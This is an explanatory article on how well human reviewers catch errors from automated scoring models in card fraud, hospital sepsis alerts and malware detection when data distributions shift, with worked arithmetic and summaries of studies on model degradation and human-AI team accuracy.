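# How well human review of automated decisions works when the data change

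## What are automated scoring, human review and distribution shift?

In automated scoring, a statistical model gives each case in a large stream a number, the *score*, meant to indicate how likely the case is to have some outcome. Banks score card payments for fraud, hospitals score patients for the risk of sudden illness, child-welfare agencies score calls about possible neglect, and online platforms score posts for hate speech. Most organisations employ *reviewers*, people who can confirm or change the model's recommendations, rather than leave every decision to the score.

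A developer fits the model to old cases with known outcomes. Then fraudsters, patients or working practices change, and a score of 0.3 no longer means what it did last year. Statisticians call it *distribution shift* when the data a model receives differ from the data it learned from. Many organisations rely on reviewers to catch the resulting errors. Whether reviewers catch them depends a good deal on which cases they receive and what they see with each one.

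### From a score to a decision

A fraud model takes a payment's recorded features, such as the amount, the merchant, the hour and the cardholder's usual spending, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe the chain of controls around such a model at a payments company in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. First, the card terminal checks the PIN and the balance. Simple rules written by experts then block requests that look clearly fraudulent. The company authorises the remaining payments, then scores them with more expert-written rules and a model trained on past payments. The model's score is its estimate of the probability of fraud. Human investigators come last. The suspicious payment has already gone through by the time they call the cardholder, so they mainly prevent further fraud on the same card.

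A *threshold* is the score at which the treatment of a case changes. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a common arrangement with two thresholds. The system automatically approves payments at or below the lower threshold, automatically blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.90, a payment scored 0.02 is approved, one scored 0.40 goes to a reviewer, and one scored 0.95 is blocked. Automatic decisions can approve a fraud or block an honest customer, and Deng lets the organisation set a separate limit on each error. A *static model* is one whose parameters and two thresholds stay fixed after deployment.

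According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, some recent systems skip the investigator when a score is very high and ask the cardholder directly, for instance by text message. Systems don't have to block the top band or send the middle band to an employee.

### Four kinds of human review

The phrase "human review" covers arrangements that have little in common beyond the presence of a person.

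In one arrangement, a person sees the score and decides every case. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) call this human oversight in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of ways to combine people and models. In their content moderation example, a moderator sees a message and the model's verdict on it, then accepts or rejects the verdict. A rejection is an *override*.

In other systems, a person sees only the cases that the model passes on. Punzi and colleagues describe systems that assign each case either to the machine or to a human, who then decides it alone. Card fraud review partly follows this pattern. Investigators receive only alerts, but the software also shows them each alert's score, so both the model's choice of cases and its estimates influence their work.

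Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) write in *FIA Framework* that alert systems routinely send analysts some randomly chosen payments, whatever their score, because existing models may miss new kinds of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues are much less hopeful about this approach. They say investigators have to concentrate on the most suspicious payments and would ignore requests to check probably genuine ones just to gather information. Practice evidently differs between firms.

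Finally, a person may hear appeals brought by people affected by a decision. The nearest equivalent in card fraud is a dispute, in which a cardholder reports a payment that the bank let through. Disputes arrive late because they depend on when cardholders read their statements. The company that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe treats any payment as genuine if it hasn't been disputed after a certain number of days.

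These differences matter most when the model is wrong. For example, a fraudulent payment might get a score of 0.01, which is too low to trigger an alert. A reviewer who decides every case will see it, an auditor may come across it by chance, and a reviewer who handles appeals will see it if the cardholder notices and appeals. Even a skilled reviewer will never see it if they handle only alerts.

### One day of card payments

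Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags the 1,000 highest-scoring payments for review and approves the rest. For simplicity, it blocks no payments automatically. The flagged payments include 160 of the 200 fraudulent ones.

| | Flagged for review | Approved automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Genuine | 840 | 98,960 | 99,800 |
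| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Three ratios describe this day:

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the outcome: 200 / 100,000, or 0.2%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that truly have it: 160 / 1,000, or 16%.
- *Recall* is the share of true cases that the model flags: 160 / 200, or 80%.

A base rate of 0.2% matches the two sets of online payments by European cardholders that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues analysed, but it is high for card payments as a whole. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, counts about 17 million fraudulent payments among the 111 billion made in 2024 with cards from the European Economic Area, a rate of 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as those made online, and 0.003% for payments in person.

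Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is this rare. The model in the example treats 99,120 payments correctly, counting a flag as right for a fraud and wrong for a genuine payment, but a program that approved everything would get 99,800 right and catch no fraud. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision matters to reviewers because it determines what share of their alerts are false alarms. Here the share is about five in six, even though fraud is 80 times as common in the review queue as among all payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start ignoring alerts when too many prove false, and therefore judge a system by the share of frauds among the alerts that investigators have time to check. Recall limits how much fraud review can catch. Even perfect reviewers would find only 160 frauds a day, because the model doesn't flag the other 40.

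A reviewer cannot use any of the three ratios to judge whether to believe an individual score. That depends on the model's *calibration*, the agreement between its scores and observed frequencies. With good calibration, 30% of the payments with a score of 0.3 turn out to be fraudulent. The 1,000 flagged payments in the example should then have an average score of 0.16, and the 99,000 others an average of about 0.0004. A calibrated model can still be a bad one, as *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) points out. A model that gave every payment a score of 0.002 would be perfectly calibrated here but useless. Thresholds still depend on calibration, however. If 10% of the payments with a score of 0.05 come to be fraudulent, a bank that set its lower threshold at 0.05 is accepting twice the risk it chose at that point, and it cannot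 detect this from the scores alone.

### Three ways for the data to shift

Write X for the features of a case and Y for its outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) is how common each kind of payment is. P(Y|X), which a fraud model estimates, is how likely a payment of that kind is to be fraud. The same joint distribution also equals P(X|Y) P(Y), where P(Y) is the base rate of fraud and P(X|Y) is how common each kind of payment is among frauds and among genuine payments. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) uses both forms to define the main types of shift.

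*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, people buy more before the holidays, and they buy different things. If an expensive late-night order from a toy shop is as likely to be fraudulent in December as in June, only the mix of payments has changed.

Under *prior shift*, the base rate P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, if thieves obtain a large batch of stolen card numbers and use them just as earlier thieves did, fraud might double while each fraud still looks like the old ones. Souza and colleagues note that P(Y|X) may also change. A kind of payment that used to include 10 frauds and 90 genuine purchases would now include 20 frauds and the same 90 purchases. The probability of fraud would rise from 10% to about 18%, so a model that still returned 0.10 would underestimate it.

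*Concept drift* is a change over time in P(Y|X), so that payments with the same features become more or less likely to be fraudulent. Prior shift often causes it, as in the example just given. It can also happen with no change in the base rate, when fraudsters switch methods. For example, small subscription payments that were nearly always honest may become the usual way to test a stolen card. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) observe in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that a new form of fraud changes the probabilities only for payments that resemble it, and that other frauds may continue as before. The model can then be very inaccurate on those payments while remaining reliable on the rest.

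Real changes rarely fit just one type. Souza and colleagues show that moving all the feature values in one direction can change both factors at once. They see no reason to believe that such simultaneous changes are rare, as an older classification by Moreno-Torres and colleagues treated them. The definitions also overlap. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), some changes count as both covariate shift and prior shift unless the definition of covariate shift also requires P(X|Y) to change.

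Names for the types of distribution shift vary between papers. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y), and report that other writers use "prior probability shift" for a change in P(Y|X). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists the competing terms in a table. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives "virtual concept drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "distributional shift" as a name for a change in P(Y|X) alone. The formulas are therefore a more reliable basis for comparing two studies than the names.

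### The pace and the cause of change

Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. A *sudden* change replaces the old pattern on an identifiable date; *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on consumer behaviour as an example. *Gradual* change takes longer. Webb and colleagues write that when banks introduced cards with chips, new types of fraud became more common as more customers received the cards, and that the drift would end once everyone had one. Specialists often distinguish two forms of slow change. In "incremental" drift the data pass through intermediate states, whereas in "gradual" drift in the narrow sense the old and new patterns coexist and the new one takes a growing share.

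*Recurring* change is the return of an earlier pattern, such as holiday shopping each year. It is the easiest kind of change to prepare for if the training data include an earlier occurrence.

*Adversarial* change differs from these in its cause, and it may be fast or slow. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) distinguishes it from ordinary drift in three ways: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the model in use because the attacker probes that model before trying to get past it, and the change is meant to defeat the model. A fraudster who finds that purchases above €500 tend to attract a check can switch to purchases of €450. This kind of shift is awkward for human review because getting past the model means getting a low score, and reviewers of alerts do not see payments with low scores.

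### Effective compared with what?

Whether human review is effective depends on what it is compared with, and there are three possible comparisons. The first is the model alone. In the card example, the bank would have to either block all 1,000 flagged payments without a check, including 840 genuine ones, or let them all through. The second is people alone, who would have to search 100,000 payments for 200 frauds. The third is the same team before the data changed, when the model flagged 160 frauds a day for review.

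Combining people with AI can look helpful when compared with people alone but harmful when compared with the better of the two. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in g, the gap between two average performances in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages predict little about any one workplace. The analysis also left out simple predictive models of the sort that score payments. Its predecessor, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly such older systems and found the same pattern, with a gain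 of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two. In that earlier study, "human augmentation" means a gain over the person alone, while "synergy" means that the team beats both the person and the model, which is also known as *complementary performance*.

Neither meta-analysis compares a team's performance with its own past performance, which is the comparison that matters to customers when a model is getting worse. Reviewers may correct many of a degraded model's errors, so that the team easily outperforms the model alone, while the bank still stops far fewer frauds than it did a year earlier.

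## Why does a fixed model get worse after deployment?

A fixed model's scores reflect the relationship between inputs and outcomes at the time of training, so they become less accurate when the cases, the records or the outcomes change. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) lists changes in hospitals' patient populations, care practices, policies and the way staff record information. Models that detect fraud or malware also face people who try to defeat them. Any model that guides decisions can also change the outcomes it predicts.

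Some of these causes make the model's scores too high or too low but leave the cases in the right order, while others also disrupt that order.

### The population changes

The simplest change is that the outcome becomes more common. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes this happening to online merchants. Fraudsters constantly test a merchant's defences, and when they find a loophole they place many more orders, so the fraud rate jumps.

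If only the base rate changes (prior shift), simple arithmetic gives the size of the error. It is easiest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. By Bayes' rule,

odds of fraud given X = [P(X|fraud) / P(X|genuine)] × [P(fraud) / P(genuine)]

Under prior shift the first bracket stays the same and only the second moves. Suppose a model has good calibration for a shop where 1% of payments are fraudulent, and the rate then rises to 4%. The second bracket goes from 1/99 to 4/96, so it grows by a factor of 4.125, and the odds for every payment grow by the same factor. For a payment with a score of 0.30:

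- old odds: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429
- new odds: 0.429 × 4.125 = 1.768
- new probability: 1.768 / 2.768 = 0.64

The static model still returns 0.30. Other scores are off by different amounts:

| Score from the static model | Actual probability of fraud at the new base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 |

A reviewer who knows that fraud has quadrupled can't correct for it by quadrupling the score, because 0.30 would become 1.20 and a probability can't exceed 1. A shop that automatically approves payments scored up to 0.05 would also have to lower that limit to about 0.013 so that payments at the limit still carry a 5% risk of fraud.

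### Why ranking can survive while calibration fails

Multiplying all the odds by 4.125 does not change their order. The payment scored 0.30 is still more suspicious than the one scored 0.05, so a reviewer who works down the list from the top still sees the most suspicious payments first.

The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC compares one fraud with one genuine payment at a time, it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. Prior shift therefore leaves it unchanged, and a bank that monitored only the AUROC would not detect the shift.

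However, losses can rise even when the model still ranks payments well. In the example of 100,000 card payments a day, suppose that fraud doubles from 200 payments to 400, and that the bank still reviews every payment above the score that used to produce 1,000 alerts. Recall stays at 80%, so the alerts now include 320 frauds. The total number of alerts rises to about 1,160, and precision rises from 16% to about 28%. The model seems to reviewers to have improved, but the number of frauds it misses has risen from 40 a day to 80.

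Ranking fails when a change affects some kinds of case and not others. If thieves start testing stolen cards with small subscription payments, those payments should move up the list past others that are no riskier than before. Recalibration, which fits a new conversion from scores to probabilities, doesn't usually move them up because it tends to keep the old order. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes a similar point about a model's confidence in its answers. If the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, adjusting the confidence scores afterwards doesn't help, because the adjustment rarely changes their order.

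### The sepsis alert in spring 2020

It is often hard to tell which kind of change has occurred. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product widely used in US hospitals, scores inpatients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted the model's alerts in four health systems, using the same alert threshold throughout and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

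The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 in the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to 6,634 in the week three weeks after it. Over the same period, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of the increase in that share arose because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14% of the patients who remained. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, patients whose scores overstated their risk, or both. Sicker patients with correct scores would be covariate shift, and overstated risk would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their figures show that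 the workload grew but not whether the scores had become less reliable. They add that even accurate alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospital procedures for sepsis assume a bacterial infection.

### Working practices change the data

Clinicians also produce much of the data behind the score. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. That figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent performance therefore came from data that reflected what doctors had already begun to do. If a hospital changes when its doctors order cultures, the scores will change even if patients are just as ill as before.

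*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on unchanged models in daily use. The study followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One scored ward patients' risk of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, another scored patients for sepsis, a third supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and the last estimated 30-day risk from CT and MR images. Each produced between 68,000 and 1.24 million scores. Nobody altered the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time.

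Kopanitsa measured ranking with the AUROC and calibration mainly with the *calibration slope*, which relates the log odds of the actual outcomes to the log odds given by the scores. A slope of 1 is ideal. At a slope of 0.71, two patients whose scores differ by 1 in log odds differ by only 0.71 in the log odds of the actual outcome, so the scores exaggerate the differences between patients.

| System | AUROC: validation | AUROC: months 0–5 | AUROC: month 6 onward | Slope: validation | Slope: months 0–5 | Slope: month 6 onward |
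|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Imaging | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUROC had changed by only 0.01. The imaging system was an exception, with the smallest fall in calibration slope and the largest fall in AUROC.

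A change in base rate (prior shift) cannot explain much of this. It would add the same amount to every patient's log odds and leave the slope at 1, but all four slopes fell. The outcomes also stayed about as common as before. Transfers to intensive care, for instance, varied only between 8.7% and 9.1%.

Missing and late inputs are a more likely explanation than changes in patient demographics. As the share of missing inputs rose, calibration tended to fall, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42 in the four systems. The coefficients for demographic changes were between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. In the ward and sepsis systems, missing data increased most among recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed. The imaging system's decline correlated most closely with changes in which features were available.

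A hospital can also detect these problems early, because it can count missing and late inputs at the moment of scoring. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive in the ward system and two to eight weeks in the diagnostic one. Kopanitsa related each period's missing and late inputs to calibration in later periods, and found that the data problems came before or alongside the decline in calibration. They may therefore be a warning sign for an organisation still waiting for outcomes.

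The results are associations, and a hospital under strain might both record data late and treat its patients differently. Four systems in one organisation are a small sample. The study also excluded any system whose operators had retrained it or changed its thresholds, which may have removed some of the worst declines and some well-maintained models.

### Opponents adapt

Malware writers, like card fraudsters, adapt to get past detectors. The best public record of how this affects detectors comes from Android malware, because researchers have large archives of dated apps.

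Researchers used to test malware detectors on random splits of such archives. This overstates performance, because the training data then include relatives of malware that had not yet appeared when a real detector would have been built. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) instead trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They collected 129,728 apps, about 10% of them malware. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. For a detector called DREBIN, F1 was 0.91 with random splits but 0.58 in time order. For another, MaMaDroid, it was 0.83 with random splits and 0.32 in time order. These differences measure how much random splits overstated the detectors' performance, not how much a deployed detector got worse over time.

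Two newer benchmarks follow detectors for longer. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The F1 score of LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, fell from 97% on held-out apps from those years to 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and to 47% on apps from 2018 to 2025. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained on apps from 2013 alone, and the same method's F1 fell more steeply, from 92% on apps from 2014 to 40% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and to 36% on apps from 2018 to 2025.

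A fall in F1 can reflect a change in the base rate as well as a decline in the detector, because precision falls when malware is scarce. Pendlebury and colleagues found that one version of MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were, with the apps in time order in both tests. In the *LAMDA* data, malware is scarce in 2017 and from 2023 to 2025, and the sharpest drops in F1 came between 2016 and 2017 and between 2023 and 2024. Some of those drops may therefore reflect the make-up of the test set.

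The share of malware that a detector misses does not have this problem, and it also rose, from about 2% in the training years to 51% and then 64%. Over the same period, false alarms fell from 2.7% of harmless apps to 1.3%.

Haque and colleagues ran the same detectors on an older collection, API Graph, where ranking declined much less. A LightGBM model trained on 2012 had an AUROC of 0.99 on apps from 2013 and still 0.96 on apps from 2015 to 2018. But the share of malware it missed rose from 22% to 45% between those periods. Most malware still scored higher than most harmless apps, but much more of it fell below the fixed threshold. Prior shift could not have caused this, because it leaves the missed share unchanged; the malware itself had come to look different. A lower threshold would have caught some of the missed malware but raised more false alarms. It would have helped less on the *LAMDA*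 data, where the AUROC itself dropped from nearly 1 to between 0.74 and 0.78.

Malware that changes to avoid detection explains only part of this decline. Haque and colleagues mention one example, SoumniBot, a trojan that scrambles the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions. But Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps drifted further from their 2013 pattern than those of malware did, probably because Android and developers' habits had changed. Few organisations would keep using a 2013 detector unchanged until 2025. Retraining helps, but the extended version of the earlier work, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

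### The model's decisions change later outcomes

An accurate risk score can look wrong after staff act on it. Suppose a hospital's model gives 100 patients a score of 0.30, and 30 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Staff treat all 100 early and prevent half of the deteriorations. The records then show that only 15 of the 100 deteriorated, so the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

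Kopanitsa warns that this problem, known as label feedback, makes outcomes hard to use as an independent check on a model. It also complicates retraining, since a new model fitted to these records would score the same patients at about 0.15. If staff then treated fewer of them, more would deteriorate. The study did not model the effect, so it does not show how much of the measured decline came from treatment that worked.

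Something similar happens in card fraud. Investigators' calls prevent later frauds on a stolen card, so the records contain fewer frauds of the kind the model catches. Fraudsters also switch to payments that get low scores. Together, these changes leave a larger share of the remaining fraud in the part of the data where the model is weakest.

### Do all models get worse?

The broadest early test comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. Their 32 datasets covered departure delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, patients' waiting times at four hospital facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They applied four standard methods to each dataset: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments for each of the 128 pairs of dataset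 and method. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, then compared its error at some later date with its error at the start.

Performance declined in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. Vela and colleagues had chosen datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, and pairs in which the model predicted well at first, so neither a sudden shock nor a poor initial model accounts for the result. In some pairs the error grew slowly, while in others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. In still others the typical error remained modest but the gap between good and bad runs widened, a change that would be hidden if only the average error were reported.

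Some models did not get worse. One model of patient traffic kept its accuracy for several years although the data contained outliers and a downward trend. Ridge regression on the Basel weather was also stable, but a neural network trained on the same data performed well for a year and then broke down. Vela and colleagues conclude that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. The weather comparison supports only the narrower claim that the same change can make one model fail while another stays stable. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can change even when the outcome looks steady, so drift may have contributed more than they allow. Also, 26 of the 32 datasets concern flight delays or share prices, so 91% is a doubtful estimate for hospitals or banks.

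When models get worse, the loss can be small. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* considers a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and used on those admitted from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. That decline, over nearly a decade, is much smaller than the malware detectors' decline over two or three years. Decline also isn't always steady. The detectors that Haque and colleagues tested did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018.

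A model's performance can depend as much on where it runs as on how old it is. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital stays, the AUROC of the second version of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. That difference of 0.10 is larger than any decline Kopanitsa measured over time.

Most models that nobody updates probably get worse, but not all of them do. Age alone is a weak predictor of how far a model's scores have fallen. Malware benchmarks are also a poor guide to the typical rate of decline, because their makers built them to study drift.

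### What these studies leave out

Almost none of this research measures what reviewers did as the scores got worse. Vela and colleagues and the malware benchmarks tested models without human reviewers. Kopanitsa did not measure how far clinicians trusted or relied on the scores, or what the organisation did about the decline. The study does include logs of whether staff acknowledged or overrode alerts in the ward and sepsis systems, but these responses had no clear association with calibration. The logs also don't show whether any particular override was correct.

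The gap extends to computer security, where analysts screen alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools for that work. Few had evidence from real operations, and comparatively little evidence showed that the tools remain effective as conditions change.

Davis and colleagues write that the maintenance of clinical models has long relied on complaints from users. At Michigan, nurses' complaints got the sepsis alerts paused. But the nurses were complaining about the number of alerts, and a model can fail without producing more of them. In the *LAMDA* tests, the share of malware missed rose from about 2% to 64% while false alarms fell. Analysts who saw only the detector's alerts would have had little reason to complain.

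## Does human review help more when cases differ from the training data?

When a model gets worse, reviewers have more errors to correct and fewer right answers to overturn by mistake. Human review can therefore become more useful even if the reviewers don't improve, though the decisions may still get much worse.

### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

Take yes-or-no decisions in which a reviewer sees the model's recommendation on every case and has the last word. Three quantities determine the result:

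- *a* is the share of cases on which the model is right.
- *c* is the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct.
- *h* is the share of the model's right answers that reviewers spoil by overriding them.

The final decision is right if the model is right and the reviewer leaves its answer alone, or if the model is wrong and the reviewer corrects it:

team accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

If a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and h is the share of its right decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones, then review changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − ah. Review helps only when a is below c / (c + h).

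Suppose reviewers correct 40% of the model's errors and change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Review then improves overall accuracy only if the model's own accuracy is below about 89% (0.40 / 0.45).

| Model alone | Right answers kept | Errors corrected | Team accuracy | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 4.0% | 89.5% | −0.5 points |
| 70% | 66.5% | 12.0% | 78.5% | +8.5 points |

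A manager who compared the team with the model would conclude that review had begun to work, even though customers would see accuracy fall by 11 points. To bring accuracy back to 89.5%, reviewers would have to correct 77% of the model's errors instead of 40%, without wrongly changing any more of its correct answers.

Overrides would also rise from 8.5% to 15.5% of cases, even though c and h stayed the same, so a rise in overrides is not evidence that reviewers have become more alert.

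In practice c and h may change along with the cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) measures how closely human forecasts follow a model's, and finds that the relationship can change with the topic in ways that are hard to anticipate. An organisation that measured c and h on last year's cases can't assume that those values still hold.

Reviewers also need some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. If they override at random, c equals h and the gain becomes h(1 − 2a), which is negative for any model that is right more than half the time.

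The formula weights all errors equally, but some are usually worse than others. In the card example, suppose the software recommended blocking all 1,000 flagged payments, of which 840 are genuine. Reviewers with the same c and h would release 336 genuine payments and 8 frauds. Accuracy would improve greatly, but the bank would lose money if releasing a fraud cost more than 42 times as much as blocking a genuine payment.

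### Does a weaker model make a better partner?

Improving on the model alone is easy when the model is bad. Complementary performance requires the team to outperform both the model alone and the person alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it for a particular task and set of cases, so a team that achieved it on last year's payments may not achieve it on this year's.

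Distribution shift could plausibly make complementary performance easier to achieve. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with a model about as accurate as they were, and the teams did better than either alone. Most earlier experiments had used models much better than the participants, who could add little. A shift that lowers a strong model's accuracy to human level might give people more to contribute.

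The meta-analyses offer some support for the view that human review helps more in such cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, divided their 370 results by whether the person or the model did better alone. Teams did worse than the model alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the model was the better of the two, and better than the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was.

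Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an experiment that used the same interface and the same model accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the model's help, which was still less than the model alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model's help. To raise accuracy from the model's 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model.

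Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis, of generative AI, is less encouraging. *AutoAnalysis* found that teams of a person and an AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. When the person was stronger, the teams therefore showed little or no complementary performance (doing better than both the person and the AI alone).

Both analyses compare different experiments, so they are limited in what they can show about a model that is getting worse. People did well on the bird task because they could recognise birds. When fraud changes, the model may start to perform worse than the investigators even though the investigators have learned nothing new.

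Even a reviewer who is as accurate as the model can help only if the two fail on different cases. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 91% of cases, compared with 70% if they fail on exactly the same cases. A new kind of fraud that looks honest to both makes them more likely to fail on the same cases.

### Young defendants and short biographies

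Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested the argument directly with three tasks. In the first, participants predicted whether a US defendant released before trial would break the terms of release. In the second, they predicted whether a US defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

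Liu and colleagues created a shift by withholding some kinds of case from the models' training data. They trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. They then used younger defendants and shorter biographies as out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike those in the training data.

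Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 participants for each task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. The researchers divided the participants into six equal groups. One group had no help from the model, two saw its predictions only during practice, and three saw them both during practice and while making their decisions.

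The table gives the accuracy of the unaided group and of the model, in per cent.

| Task | In-distribution: people | In-distribution: model | Out-of-distribution: people | Out-of-distribution: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

Every group in every task did significantly worse than the model on cases that resembled the training data. The gap was smaller on cases that differed from the training data, and this narrowing was significant for every group except one in the pretrial task. Even on these cases, no group did significantly better than the model, and all six groups in the profession task still did significantly worse.

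Much of the narrowing came from the model's decline. On young defendants in the pretrial task, the model lost 13.4 points and unaided people lost 5.0. People ended up within two points of the model because they had less accuracy to lose. This met Bansal and colleagues' condition of similar accuracy, but complementary performance still didn't appear. People did better on short biographies than on long ones, but the model was still 8.2 points ahead on the short ones.

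### Opposite patterns of agreement

The gap narrowed for different reasons in different tasks. In the tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often when the defendant was young. In the pretrial task, they rejected more of its wrong predictions, which raised c. In five of the six groups, they also rejected more of its correct predictions, which raised h and offset part of the benefit.

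On older defendants, reviewers showed no ability to tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. They tended to agree with the wrong predictions at least as often as with the right ones, so c was no higher than h. Reviewers like that can only reduce the accuracy of a model that is right 68% of the time.

The pattern was reversed for biographies. Participants agreed with the model slightly more often on the short ones, where it was less accurate. The difference was under 4 points and statistically significant in only one group. The extra agreement was mainly with correct predictions, so h fell while c hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that short biographies leave readers unsure and more willing to accept the model's answer, whereas readers of long ones become confident enough to overrule the model when it is right.

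Liu and colleagues read the results for defendants as a sign that people can detect a model's mistakes better out of distribution. But in the pretrial task, agreement with wrong predictions also fell among participants who did not see the predictions while deciding, and so could not have spotted errors in them. Their agreement fell because their own guesses about young defendants differed more from the model's. That difference is useful to a team, but it doesn't show that people recognise when a model is likely to be wrong.

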